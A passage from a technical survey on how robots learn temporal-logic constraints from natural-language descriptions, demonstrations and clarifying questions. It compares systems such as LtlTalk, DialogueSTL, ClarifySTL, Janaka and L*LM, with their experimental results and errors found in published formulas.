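A description and a demonstration together can still fit several rules. If the learner can write those rules out, it can look for a case on which they disagree and ask the user about it. It might ask in words, such as "Is the colleague off limits as well?", or show the user an example to accept or reject. Two systems, one from 2020 and one from 2022, combine descriptions, demonstrations and questions. Their language processing is long out of date, but tests of the earlier system also measured how well it did without the description, without the questions and without the negative examples it infers.

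### From one demonstration to one rule

*Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020) presents LtlTalk, a system for instructing a simulated robot that can pick up coloured items on a grid of dry tiles, wet tiles and walls. When the user types a command that LtlTalk cannot parse, it prompts her to demonstrate the command once by steering the robot. It then searches for a temporal-logic formula that expresses what she meant.

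A single demonstration fits too many formulas, so LtlTalk uses two assumptions about the user to generate negative examples from it. The first, "no excessive trace", is that the user stops as soon as the task is done, so any version of the trajectory that stops earlier is a failure. The second, "no excessive effort", is that the user picks up only what the task needs, so the same trajectory with fewer items picked up is also a failure. Neither assumes that the user took the best route, so both are weaker than the assumption in inverse constraint learning that the expert minimises cost.

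A solver, which is a program that searches for solutions to a list of conditions, then looks for formulas up to a fixed size that are true of the demonstration and false of every negative example. The description biases this search. For each operator or fact o that might appear in the formula, LtlTalk compares its wording with the description d:

h(o, d) = overlap(o, d) / (|o| + |d|)

The overlap counts shared words and synonyms. The solver favours formulas that contain high-scoring parts, so the word "red" makes it more likely to choose a formula about red items. It also favours small formulas, because otherwise it could raise the score by including everything. Word order does not affect the score, so if the command is to fetch a red item and then a green one, the words indicate both colours but the solver has to get their order from the demonstration.

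LtlTalk keeps a short list of formulas, ranked in the order the solver found them. It takes the two at the top, ψ₁ and ψ₂, and asks the solver for a trajectory that satisfies exactly one of them:

(ψ₁ ∧ ¬ψ₂) ∨ (¬ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂)

The solver can also choose the layout of the trajectory's world. It looks for a short trajectory in a simple world so that the user can judge it quickly. When she accepts or rejects the example, LtlTalk deletes every formula inconsistent with her answer, and repeats the process until only one formula is left.

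Gavran and colleagues illustrate this with the command "take one red item from (7,4)". The user steers the robot from tile (2,4) to tile (7,4) and picks up a red item. Stopping anywhere along the way counts as a failure. "No excessive effort" adds nothing, because she picked up only one item. Four candidates fit:

- pick up one red item at (7,4);
- pick up one item of any colour at (7,4);
- pick up every red item at (7,4);
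- cross a wet tile, then pick up every red item at (7,4).

The demonstration fit both "one red item" and "every red item" because the tile held only one, and the route happened to cross water. LtlTalk first shows a world in which (7,4) holds only a green triangle and the robot picks it up. The user rejects this, which rules out "any colour". LtlTalk then shows a world with two red items on the tile, where the robot arrives without getting wet and takes one of them. The user accepts, which rules out both "every red item" and the requirement to cross water.

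The original world had only one red item, so no trajectory there could have distinguished "one" from "every". By creating a new world, LtlTalk can ask the user about situations that the original does not contain. It then stores the command as a general pattern, so "take every triangle item from (4,0)" needs no new demonstration.

### What LtlTalk could do without each kind of evidence

Gavran and colleagues wrote ten tasks and ran each one five times, because the solver can return different formulas on different runs. They allowed formulas of up to four parts and kept five candidates. The full method asked 2.4 questions per run on average. These are the numbers of runs, out of 50, in which each version found the intended formula:

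| Version | Formula found |
|---|---|
| Full method | 38 |
| No description | 9 |
| No questions, top candidate only | 15 |
| No questions, two demonstrations | 22 |
| No "no excessive trace" | 16 |

The intended formula was among the five candidates in 38 runs, and the full method got the same number right. The questions therefore picked out the right formula whenever it was on the list, and the twelve failures occurred because the solver had left it off. Ten of them came from two tasks whose formulas had five parts, one more than the limit. When the researchers raised the limit, LtlTalk solved one of the two tasks.

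The description helped by getting the right formula onto the list. Gavran and colleagues point out that a longer list would eventually have included the formula without the description, but that would have meant a longer wait and more questions for the user.

A second demonstration helped less than the questions. With it, the right formula ranked first in 22 runs instead of 15, while the questions raised the number of correct results from 15 to 38. But the second demonstration corrected one error that the questions had not. The command was to get one item from each of two places, and after one demonstration LtlTalk chose a shorter formula that fixed the order of the visits. With two demonstrations and the higher size limit, it found the formula that left the order free.

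Dropping "no excessive effort" did less damage than dropping "no excessive trace". LtlTalk failed on one task that it could otherwise solve at the higher size limit. Gavran (2022) reports in his thesis, *Planning and Specification Problems for Multi-Robot Systems, Powered by Formal Methods*, that this change also brought the user's waiting time below ten seconds on every task.

Gavran and colleagues do not report who answered the questions in these runs. They checked the results against a target formula for each task, and a program could have used that formula to answer the questions, but they describe neither a simulated user nor any participants. Their method chose the right formula every time it was on the list, as it would if all the answers were correct.

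LtlTalk's search cannot recover a deleted formula. The right formula always agrees with the right answer, so a wrong answer from the user always deletes it. If users misjudged 5 per cent of the examples, then with an average of 2.4 questions per run, LtlTalk would lose the right formula in about 12 per cent of the runs that should have found it. It can limit the damage later, because whenever it parses a new command, it offers a ranked list of ways to carry it out. The user's choices then lower the ranking of patterns it learned wrongly.

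### Matching phrases to predicates

*Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Mohammadinejad, Thomason and Deshmukh, 2022) presents DialogueSTL, which builds formulas only from parts that match the words, whereas LtlTalk considers any formula up to a certain size and treats the words as a hint. DialogueSTL uses signal temporal logic, which adds measured quantities and time limits to the usual operators. For example, F[0,15] means "at some time in the next 15 seconds".

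DialogueSTL splits the command "turn on the lamp and pick up the cube" into two verb phrases and a connective. A small classifier matches each phrase to one of 15 predicates, which are statements such as "lampOn" that are true or false at each moment. The researchers trained and tested the classifier on 81 sample phrases, using the language model GPT-3 to generate paraphrases, and it labelled 93 per cent of the held-out phrases correctly. DialogueSTL matches "and" to the logical operator by comparing numerical representations of words, and it always adds "eventually" as a possible operator. It then lists the formulas within a range of lengths that use each matched predicate exactly once, which gives nine formulas for this command.

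DialogueSTL can ask four kinds of question:

- whether the tasks must happen in a particular order;
- which object or place a predicate refers to;
- how long an operator's time limit is;
- how else the user would word a phrase that the classifier could not match confidently.

If the user says that the lamp must come before the cube, six of the nine formulas go. The remaining three are:

- lampOn ∧ itemOnRobot
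- lampOn ∧ F(itemOnRobot)
- F(lampOn ∧ F(itemOnRobot))

Only the last of these allows the lamp to be off at the start, so a demonstration that begins that way rules out the other two. The user's answers about the time limits and the choice of cube complete the formula. DialogueSTL also inserts pauses into the demonstration and asks the user whether the result is still acceptable, which is closer to how LtlTalk asks questions.

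In the experiments, a simulated user answered every question correctly. The researchers paraphrased ten commands with GPT-3 and counted how often DialogueSTL found exactly the right formula.

| Type of command | Demonstrations | Average questions | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions: walls; water | 2 | 1.0 | 80%; 90% |
| Single tasks | 1 | 1.1 | 100%; 80% |
| Tasks in sequence | 1 | 3.0–3.1 | 90%; 72%; 77%; 71% |
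| One task or another | 2 | 1.1 | 81%; 100% |

DialogueSTL found the two prohibitions about as often as the eight tasks, with averages of 85 and 84 per cent. The differences between individual commands may mean little. Mohammadinejad and colleagues report 107 paraphrases per command in one place and 107 in total in another. If 107 is the total, each command had about eleven, and the gap between 80 and 90 per cent is roughly one paraphrase. They did not test DialogueSTL without its questions or without its demonstrations, so the results do not show how much either contributed.

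For each prohibition, the simulated user was asked only how long it should last. The user answered 1,000 seconds, so the learned rule was to stay out of the water for the next 1,000 seconds, whereas a constraint in the strict sense does not expire.

### Why a prohibition needs a different kind of negative example

For prohibitions, DialogueSTL needed two demonstrations, one that obeyed the rule and one that broke it. For single tasks and sequences, it needed only one successful demonstration, because it generated the failures itself by cutting that demonstration short. Mohammadinejad and colleagues call this "no excessive effort", which is the same idea as LtlTalk's "no excessive trace". Neither group explains why prohibitions are different, so the explanation here is an inference from the two designs.

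In robotics, "eventually" typically expresses reaching a goal and "always" expresses safety (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026, *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*). If a robot reaches its charger only at the last step of a demonstration, any shortened version that stops earlier violates the rule "eventually at the charger". Cutting the demonstration short can't produce a violation of an "always" rule such as "never enter the water", because a robot that stays out of the water for the whole run also stays out for any early part of it.

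Using the shortened runs as negative examples anyway would make the learner delete the correct rule, "never enter the water". The learner would require a formula that is false for every negative example, and this rule is true for all the shortened runs.

LtlTalk avoids the problem by leaving pure prohibitions out. It handles only tasks that the robot can complete in a finite run, and it excludes rules that a robot could satisfy by doing nothing. Two of its ten tasks do contain a prohibition, such as "reach (4,1), but remain dry in the process". Its formula is

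dry U at(4,1)

The prohibition applies only until the robot arrives. A run that stops early fails because the robot never gets there, so the shortened runs are valid negative examples. But they don't show that the robot must stay dry, because "reach (4,1)" alone fits the demonstration and all the shortened runs equally well. The prohibition has to come from the word "dry" and the user's answers. The full method found the formula with both the goal and the prohibition in all five of its runs.

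To learn a pure prohibition, the learner needs a negative example, in which the robot does something it should not. Gavran and colleagues argue that people find it confusing to demonstrate how not to do a task, and with a real robot the user might have to drive it into the water. The learner could instead infer the violation from a shorter route that the user did not take, as in inverse constraint learning, but it would then have to assume that she wanted a short route.

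A question can provide the same evidence with less effort from the user, who does not have to think of the violation or perform it. The learner draws a trajectory that reaches the goal by wading, and the user rejects it. LtlTalk's method for generating distinguishing examples could in principle generate such questions if its candidates included pure prohibitions, but Gavran and colleagues did not try this.

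### Choosing the question

Suppose the learner expects the user to answer yes with probability p. A yes removes the candidates that predicted no, which together have probability 1 − p. A no removes the others, which have probability p. On average, the question removes

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is largest when p is one half, so a yes/no question removes most when it splits the remaining probability evenly.

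In the desk example, after the person has demonstrated one wide route, the probabilities are 1/9 for no constraint, 2/9 for the laptop alone, 2/9 for the colleague alone and 4/9 for both. The learner could ask any of these questions:

| Question | Probability of yes | Average probability removed |
|---|---|---|
| Is a route past both acceptable? | 1/9 | 0.20 |
| Is a route past only the laptop acceptable? | 1/3 | 0.44 |
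| Are both off limits? | 4/9 | 0.49 |

The learner has to use words to ask whether both are off limits, because no single route would be forbidden if both are off limits and permitted under the other three candidates.

LtlTalk chooses questions that separate the two formulas at the top of its list, not ones that split the whole list evenly, so any effect on the other formulas is due to chance. With only five candidates, this seems to have added few questions. LtlTalk needed 2.4 questions on average, which is the lowest average possible with yes/no questions if the five candidates are equally likely. The comparison is rough, because some of LtlTalk's lists may have contained two versions of the same formula, which no question can or needs to separate.

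Gavran and colleagues also tried computing the distinguishing examples in advance so that LtlTalk could show the most useful one first. The average wait for the initial candidates rose to 70 seconds, and the solver ran out of time in ten cases, so they abandoned the idea.

Choosing questions that split the candidates evenly also works for a continuous range, so a few questions can locate the distance that counts as "close". But an even split is not always the best choice for a constraint, because it ignores what the robot is about to do. Two equally likely candidates may differ only in a corner of the room that the robot has no reason to enter. A question about the path ahead may be more useful, even if the learner is fairly sure of the answer.

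The calculation also assumes that the user's answers are always correct. If one answer in ten is wrong, and the candidates that predict a yes start with a combined probability of 50 per cent, a yes should raise it to 90 per cent, not 100.

### Deciding whether to ask

Both older systems have a fixed vocabulary. LtlTalk has a predefined set of facts that can appear in a rule, and DialogueSTL has a predefined set of predicates that a phrase can match, along with the details each one needs. Language models have loosened this restriction, and some recent systems ask a language model their questions instead of a person. A system that accepts open-ended language also has to work out whether a sentence needs a question.

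*ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for engineering requirements. It translates a sentence into signal temporal logic without using a demonstration. It first checks the sentence for vagueness, which Fang and colleagues define to include missing numbers, times and conditions. If it finds any, it asks the user about it, rewrites the sentence and checks again. It then checks for ambiguity. If the sentence is ambiguous, ClarifySTL generates several formulas from it, translates them back into English, compares them and asks the user about the point on which they differ. LtlTalk also asks about differences between candidates, but it shows the difference as a trajectory.

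In ClarifySTL's worked example, one signal must decrease "for the next 30 seconds" if another exceeds 0.2. ClarifySTL asks how much the signal should decrease, and the user says 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user says the first time the other signal exceeds 0.2.

Ten people with at least three years' experience of signal temporal logic answered ClarifySTL's questions, with three of them clarifying each defective requirement. When tested on sample signals, the resulting formulas matched the results of the correct formulas 83 per cent of the time on one set of requirements and 85 per cent on the other. KGST, the strongest earlier translator tested, which does not use clarifying questions, scored 70 and 74 per cent. Fang and colleagues do not report results for ClarifySTL without its questions, so part of the gap could come from other differences between the systems.

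Asking questions did not always help. The researchers also had five general-purpose language models translate the same requirements, with and without questions, and measured the percentage of symbols that matched the correct formula. Questions raised all five models' scores by 4 to 6 percentage points on the DeepSTL set but lowered them by 1 to 3 points on STL-DivEn.

Poor judgement about when to ask may explain this. In a separate test, the same models correctly judged whether a requirement was ambiguous only 43 to 55 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for three computer science students and 93 per cent for ClarifySTL's trained detector. A model that cannot recognise ambiguity will fail to ask about some unclear sentences and will ask about some clear ones, which gives the user a chance to change something that was right. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and newer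 ones may do better. The detector's score may also overstate its accuracy, because it was trained and tested on requirements that GPT-4o had deliberately made ambiguous.

When two experts clarified the same requirement, the resulting formulas were equivalent only 87 per cent of the time.

### Asking in words and showing a case

A learner can ask for a value directly in words. "Within how many seconds?" has thousands of possible answers, and one reply settles it, whereas accepting or rejecting examples would take many rounds. If the learner asks an open question such as "What should I keep away from?", the user can name an object that is on none of its candidate lists. She can also give a reason in her reply. When the user rejects a trajectory, LtlTalk learns only that something about it was wrong, and she may have disliked a detail that none of the candidates mentions.

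But the system has to know what to ask about. Gavran and colleagues criticise earlier dialogue systems that ask for particular parts of a command, because these systems depend on knowing what form the command can take. The question can also be as unclear as the original rule. "May I go near the laptop?" leaves "near" undefined, so it is clearer to show the user a picture of the robot passing ten centimetres from the laptop.

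Showing a case also tests the formula that the robot will follow. A question in words tests only the sentence, and the translation can still go wrong after every answer is in. Published examples from three of the works discussed here contain formulas that do not match the rules they are supposed to express:

| Rule in words | Published formula | Case that reveals the mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on the lamp before picking up the purple cube (Mohammadinejad and colleagues) | F[0,10](lampOn U[0,8] itemOnRobot(purpleCube)) | The robot picks up the cube after five seconds and never turns on the lamp. The formula permits this. |
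| Avoid the epoxy floor (Tumova and colleagues) | ¬G epoxy | The robot drives across the epoxy and leaves. The formula permits this. |
| After x₁ first exceeds 0.2, x₂ decreases by 0.5 over the next 30 seconds (Fang and colleagues) | F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5) | x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at second 100. x₂ is 2 until then and decreases correctly afterwards. The formula forbids this. |

The lamp formula has the same gap as the charging rule "¬charger U dry", because it is satisfied as soon as the cube is in the robot's hand, whether or not the lamp is on. The epoxy formula has the negation in the wrong place. It only requires the robot to be off the epoxy at some point, while the intended rule, G ¬epoxy, requires the robot to be off it at all times. The ClarifySTL formula starts the 30 seconds at time zero, although the user had just said that they start when x₁ exceeds 0.2. It also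 requires x₂ to be below 0.5, rather than to decrease by 0.5.

The lamp example also shows a limit of DialogueSTL's results. The 77 per cent score on that command is how often DialogueSTL found the formula the researchers had chosen as correct, but that formula lets the robot pick up the cube in the dark.

A user who saw any of these cases could spot the error without reading the formula. LtlTalk might not show her one, because its questions end when a single candidate remains, even if that candidate is wrong. For a prohibition, a final check could show the robot doing its task in a way that the sentence seems to forbid, such as crossing the epoxy, and whether the formula allows it. If the formula allows the run but the user rejects it, the remaining candidate is wrong, and the run gives the learner the negative example it needs to search for another.

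## Language models that propose rules or judge cases

LtlTalk gets its candidate formulas from a solver and its answers from the user. A language model can replace the solver by writing candidate rules from a description and some demonstrations, or replace the user by judging whether a particular case is acceptable.

When a language model writes a formula, a program can test it on every demonstration. A formula that forbids something a careful expert did must be wrong, but the test cannot catch a formula that permits too much. When the model judges a case, the learner usually has no demonstration to check the answer against, because it asks about cases the demonstrations don't cover. However, each answer settles only one case, and later evidence can outweigh it if the learner allows for that.

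### Writing a formula and repairing it

Gupta, Komp and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations*, present Janaka, a program that learns temporal-logic formulas from demonstrations and a description in ordinary English. Each demonstration lists the facts that were true at each step. Janaka works in four steps:

1. It gives a language model the description, the demonstrations and some notes on syntax, and asks for five formulas that match the description and hold in every demonstration.
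2. It scores each formula on the demonstrations and stops if one passes a threshold.
3. If none passes, it takes the best formulas and blanks out random parts of them.
4. A solver fills in the blanks, sometimes with small new formulas, to get the highest score it can.

One test case described an app in which a user who logs in stays logged in until she logs out or her session expires. Write p for "logs in", q for "stays logged in", r for "session expires" and s for "logs out", and let X mean "at the next step". The correct formula is

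G(p → X(q U (r ∨ s)))

The model, ChatGPT 4.0, wrote F where the formula needs G. An "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so the F version holds as soon as there is one moment when nobody logs in. Every demonstration satisfied it. Its score was low, though, so Janaka repaired it to

G(p → G(q U (r ∨ s)))

The repair restored the "always" at the front but also replaced "at the next step" with another "always". If s is true only at the moment of logging out, the new formula requires a user who has logged out to come back.

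### Seventeen cases

Gupta and colleagues tested Janaka on 17 formulas that were harder than the ones they first tried from earlier work, which ChatGPT solved without help. For each of the 17, software generated demonstrations that satisfied the formula, and the researchers wrote a matching description. They then graded by hand, from 1 to 5, how well each result expressed the original formula.

| Evidence and tools | Result |
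|---|---|
| Description, demonstrations, model and solver | Adequate formula in 16 of 17 cases |
| The same, compared with the model's own formula before repair | Better in 12 cases |
| Model with description and demonstrations, compared with description alone | Better in 10 cases, same in 3 |
| Model with demonstrations but no description | No useful formula |
| Solver with demonstrations but no formulas from the model | No useful formula before the time limit |

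The description made the largest difference to the model, as it did to LtlTalk's search. Without it, the model had to guess from a list of symbols what the person cared about. The solver faced a similar problem without the model's formulas, because it had to search every possible structure. But the people who wrote these descriptions could see the correct formula, and an ordinary user's description would probably be less complete.

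More demonstrations helped only if the model got them all at once. When it got one, then three, then six, it kept patching its first formula instead of reconsidering it, and the results were worse.

The paper gives details for five of the cases. These are the results with its main scoring method:

| Case | Score before repair | Score after | Grade before | Grade after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud monitoring | 8.99 | 36.11 | 3.75 | 4.75 |
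| Critical system state | 0.21 | 0.29 | 3.75 | 4.50 |
| Home alarm | 1.72 | 4.97 | 3.75 | **2.50** |
| Factory process | 2.32 | 2.53 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| App login | 0.60 | 8.79 | 0.75 | 4.25 |

Repair took between 23 seconds and 48 minutes. It raised the score every time, but in the home alarm case it lowered the grade.

The alarm system was supposed to respond to an open window or door by checking for motion, from the next moment until it identified an intruder, and then eventually sound an alarm. Write a and b for an open window or door, c for checking, d for identifying an intruder and e for the alarm. The three formulas are:

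- Intended: G((a ∨ b) → X(c U (d ∧ F e)))
- Model's: G((a ∨ b) → X(G c U (d ∧ F e)))
- Repaired: G((a ∨ b) → F(G c ∨ (d ∧ F e)))

The model's version is too strict. Unless the system identifies an intruder at once, it has to keep checking for motion forever, and some demonstrations violated that requirement. The repaired version fits all the demonstrations because it is much looser. It lets the system wait any length of time before responding, and the system never has to check for motion if it eventually identifies an intruder and sounds the alarm.

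### What the score rewards

Janaka's score depends on whether a formula is true, when its parts hold and how complicated it is. A basic fact scores 1 if it is true and −1 if it is false. "And" multiplies the scores of its two parts. "Eventually" takes the score at the first step where its contents hold, multiplied by a discount α for each step of delay. "Always" adds up the scores at every step, with the same discount, as long as its contents never fail. Most operators also multiply the score by a second discount, β, which penalises complicated formulas.

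Suppose p is true at all three steps of a demonstration, and both discounts are 0.9. Four of the formulas that fit are:

| Formula | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| p ∧ Xp ∧ XXp | p at each of the first three steps | 0.81 |
| F p | p eventually | 0.90 |
| G p | p always | 2.44 |
| G G p | p always | 4.24 |

For learning constraints, "always" should score higher than "eventually". But G G p also scores much higher than G p, even though they mean exactly the same thing. Gupta and colleagues stop the solver from using some redundant forms, such as F F p, but putting one "always" inside another still raises the score. In the login and fraud cases, the repair replaced "at the next step" with a second "always", and the score rose to about fifteen times its earlier value for login and about four times for fraud.

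The grades are not a reliable check on the score. With a second scoring method, Janaka repaired the home alarm formula to

G((a ∨ b) → F(G c → (d ∧ F e)))

This formula received the top grade of 5.00, but an alarm system that is switched off satisfies it. Such a system never checks for motion, so the condition "G c" is false and the inner "if" statement is true. In the login case, the same method turned a formula graded 1.00 into one graded 4.25, although the repair only made the formula looser, since every run that satisfies the original also satisfies the repaired version.

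The researchers also reran Janaka until it produced formulas with high scores, and they list only the highest-graded formula for each case. The count of 16 adequate formulas out of 17 is therefore an optimistic estimate of what a user would get. Showing the user a house where a window is open and the alarm does not respond would have exposed the problem with the formula graded 5.00.

### Asking about one sequence at a time

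Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2025), in *L\*LM*, use the language model to judge cases rather than propose rules. In the first version of the paper, posted in February 2024, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues report that when they asked a model to write out a whole rule, the result had a seemingly random structure and little to do with the task. L\*LM therefore builds the rule itself and queries the model only about whether particular sequences are acceptable. The researchers call these queries membership questions because each one is about whether a sequence belongs to the set that the rule permits.

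L\*LM represents a rule as a deterministic finite automaton. This is a machine with a finite set of states Q, which begins in a start state q₀. It reads a sequence of symbols from a set Σ, one symbol at a time. A transition function δ: Q × Σ → Q determines the next state from the current state and the symbol. The machine accepts the sequence if it finishes in a state from the set of accepting states F.

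The paper's example is a robot on a grid with tiles for lava, water, drying and charging. It has three rules:

- Reach a charger.
- Never touch lava.
- After entering water, dry off before charging.

An automaton for all three needs five states. Each row below is a state, and each column gives the next state after the robot visits one kind of tile.

| State | Water | Drying tile | Charger | Lava |
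|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, not charged (start) | Wet, not charged | No change | Dry, charged | Failed |
| Wet, not charged | No change | Dry, not charged | Failed | Failed |
| Dry, charged (accepting) | Wet, charged | No change | No change | Failed |
| Wet, charged (accepting) | No change | Dry, charged | Failed | Failed |
| Failed | No change | No change | No change | No change |

This automaton contains a goal as well as constraints. A robot that is dry but not charged has not finished, but it can still succeed. Once a robot is in the failed state, it has violated a constraint, and nothing it does afterwards will make the run acceptable.

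Without the drying rule, the automaton needs only three states: not charged, charged and failed. This smaller automaton accepts the sequence "water, charger", which the larger one rejects.

L\*LM looks for distinguishing sequences, much as LtlTalk looks for distinguishing examples. It starts with any sequences already labelled acceptable or unacceptable and uses a solver to find the two smallest automata that fit them. It picks a sequence that one automaton accepts and the other rejects, then asks the language model whether that sequence is acceptable. The model can reason at length, but the program forces it to finish with "yes", "no" or "unsure". L\*LM adds a "yes" or "no" to its labelled examples and ignores an "unsure". After a fixed number of questions, it returns the smallest automaton that fits all the labels.

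If L\*LM already has a label for a sequence, it uses that label instead of querying the language model. Evidence from a person or a demonstration therefore takes priority over the model's answer. The automaton is also guaranteed to agree with the labelled examples, whereas a rule that a model writes freely may contradict them.

### The rule that the description left out

Suppose the person tells the robot to avoid lava and reach a charger but forgets to mention drying off. She also gives two demonstrations. In one, wind pushes the robot into the water, which has a 1/32 chance of happening on each move. The robot could then go straight to a charger, but it goes to a drying tile first, which takes it out of its way.

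The wind put the expert in a situation she would otherwise have had no reason to demonstrate, and her response showed the rule missing from the description.

L\*LM interprets the detour with a method from *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (DISS, 2021). DISS starts with a candidate automaton, calculates how an expert trying to satisfy it would probably behave, and compares this prediction with the demonstration. If the candidate has no drying rule, the detour is surprising, and forbidding the agent to go straight from the water to the charger would make it less so. DISS therefore labels "water, charger" as a negative example and looks for a new automaton that fits the label. If the candidate has no lava rule, DISS finds negative examples in the same way from the shortcuts through lava that the expert did not take.

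The method looks for the automaton D with the lowest value of

U(D, ξ) = −log P(ξ | D) + λ · size(D)

where ξ is the demonstration. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call U the energy. The first term is large when the demonstration is surprising, and the second is large when the automaton is complicated. The lowest energy belongs to the same automaton that Bayesian updating would rank first, if the prior probability of an automaton fell exponentially with its size.

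Suppose an expert would make the detour one time in 64 without a drying rule and half the time with one. In base-2 logarithms, the detour's surprise is 6 bits without the rule and 1 bit with it. The rule therefore saves 5 bits but adds two states to the automaton. DISS will select the automaton with the rule if the penalty per state is less than 2.5 bits. If the penalty is higher, it will select the one without the rule and attribute the detour to chance.

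DISS estimates how likely someone trying to follow a rule would be to produce a given demonstration, so it can keep the true rule even if a demonstration broke it. The wind might have blown the robot into lava, for example, or the recording might have stopped before the robot reached the charger. Strict elimination would delete the true rule in either case.

*Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (2022) applies DISS to the same task, using a set of small automata instead of one large one. This favours rules that split naturally into parts, such as "no lava" and "dry off before charging".

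L\*LM alternates between the language model and the demonstrations. In each round it asks the model questions, builds an automaton and passes it to DISS, which provides new labels for the next round. It then returns the automaton with the lowest energy from any round. If the model's mistakes lead to a poor automaton in one round, L\*LM can still return a better one from another.

### Removing the description, the demonstrations or the word "unsure"

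Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested L\*LM on the lava task with two demonstrations and the language model Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. They varied the number of questions per round from 0 to 32. In some runs they replaced the drying rule in the model's instructions with "unknown", and in some they did not let the model answer "unsure". They also compared two ways of choosing questions. The method described above asks about sequences that distinguish the two smallest automata. L\*, an algorithm Angluin published in 1987, asks about sequences to fill in the automaton's transition table.

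| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| No questions to the model, so no language | Never reached the true automaton's energy within the permitted number of rounds |
| More questions per round | Final energy tended to be lower |
| No demonstrations (the first round only) | Not enough: even with all three rules in the instructions, a good automaton took 5 to 15 rounds |
| Drying rule missing from the instructions | Little effect with distinguishing sequences; substantially worse with L\* |
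| "Unsure" not allowed | Clearly worse, especially with L\* |
| L\* in place of distinguishing sequences | Equal or worse, often finishing just above the true automaton's energy |

The researchers plot energy by round and say that many runs found the correct automaton, but they do not report how many. They say other runs found rules that were almost indistinguishable from it, given the demonstrations and this environment. That qualification matters for a constraint because two rules that lead to the same behaviour on one map may permit different things on another, as happened in the 2017 study when removing a charging tile sent the robot through lava.

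The need for 5 to 15 rounds is surprising when the instructions contained every rule, because a competent reader would not have needed any demonstrations. In that condition, the demonstrations corrected the model's mistakes about rules it already had.

Removing the drying rule from the description tests whether demonstrations can fill the gap, and L\*LM did almost as well without the rule when it used distinguishing sequences. But the language model may have guessed the rule, because the instructions still described the tiles as water, drying and recharging, and it is common knowledge that electrical equipment should be dry. A rule with no obvious rationale, such as visiting a green tile between a blue one and a yellow one, would have been a better test. In the 2024 version, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues recognise that a model may fill in common-sense rules that a person leaves out, and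 warn that this could backfire where the real rule is subtle or counterintuitive.

Allowing "unsure" helped because the model often gave a definite answer after writing in its reasoning that the answer was unknown. L\*LM treated these guesses as facts and added extra states to the automaton to fit them. The L\* version cannot skip a question, so the researchers counted "unsure" as "no", which still worked better than forcing the model to guess. For a constraint, this is also cautious, because the robot avoids whatever the model could not judge.

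L\*'s queries are also more vulnerable to guessing. Many concern sequences that don't help identify the correct small automaton, so a right answer gains little, but a wrong one can make the automaton larger than it should be. By contrast, an answer about a distinguishing sequence always eliminates at least one of the two leading candidates.

The researchers also tried having a model write a program to answer all the questions, but none of these programs helped L\*LM learn an adequate automaton. In one published example, they gave GPT-4o the first two rules and a list of labelled sequences that marked "water, charger" as unacceptable. Its program accepted any sequence with a charger and no lava, including "water, charger". Another program, which could answer "unsure", stored the listed sequences and returned "unsure" for any other sequence with a charger and no lava.

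### How often the model judged wrongly

In a separate experiment, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the judge without demonstrations. They used the Tomita grammars, seven simple rules about sequences of ones and zeros that are a common benchmark for learning automata. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo each rule in English, with four good and four bad examples, and asked 30 questions about it.

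| Rule | Wrong answers out of 30 | Extra "unsure" answers when allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Only ones | 7 | 1 |
| Repetitions of "1, 0" | 1 | 1 |
| No odd run of ones later followed by an odd run of zeros | 30 | 3 |
| Never three zeros in a row | 18 | 1 |
| Even number of ones and even number of zeros | 10 | 2 |
| Difference between the numbers of zeros and ones is a multiple of 4 | 10 | 2 |
| "0, 1" appears at most once | 30 | 3 |

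Across the seven rules, 106 of 210 answers were wrong, about as many as tossing a coin would give. The rule "never three zeros in a row" is a pure prohibition that can be checked with one glance at the sequence, but 18 of the 30 answers about it were wrong.

Letting the model answer "unsure" did not reduce the number of wrong answers for any rule. The percentage of wrong answers fell by at most about nine points, and only because the "unsure" answers increased the total number of answers. In the robot task, by contrast, "unsure" clearly helped. The option is useful only if the model chooses it in cases it would otherwise get wrong.

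Some of the errors may come from the prompts. The sixth rule as written requires a difference that is a multiple of 4, but two of the "good" examples in the same prompt have a difference of 3. In the prompt for the fifth rule, "1, 0, 0, 1" appears as a bad example, although it has two ones and two zeros. However, the researchers tried other wordings and found no difference in the results. The reported figures are also identical for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, which is odd for two models of different ability.

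The slip in the sixth prompt shows why a learner should keep examples alongside a description. A learner with only the description would have learned the wrong rule and had no sign of a problem. If it also had the examples, a program could have found that the description forbade two sequences that were supposed to be good.

These models are all old, and a current one would probably make far fewer mistakes on such short sequences. But a better model still cannot supply an arbitrary rule missing from its instructions, or remove an ambiguity from a rule it is given. The drying rule in L\*LM's instructions reads, in part, "If blue is visited, then you must visit green *before* yellow", where blue is water, green is the drying tile and yellow is the charger. Taken literally, this could forbid a robot from charging first and entering the water afterwards, because it would have visited water and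 reached the charger without drying off. The five-state automaton permits that order. When L\*LM queried the model about the sequence "charger, water", the response was yes and mentioned only that the sequence included a charger.

That answer came from a published sample of seven questions. All seven answers agreed with the automaton, but the model's reasoning mentioned only one rule each time. The same shortcut would give the wrong answer for "water, charger", which also includes a charger.

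A judge who cannot say whether a run is acceptable may still be able to say which of two runs is worse. In *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2025) propose a learner that asks for both yes/no judgements and comparisons between pairs of runs. The judge must never prefer a run that the rule forbids to one that it permits.

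### Learning from good and bad runs in text

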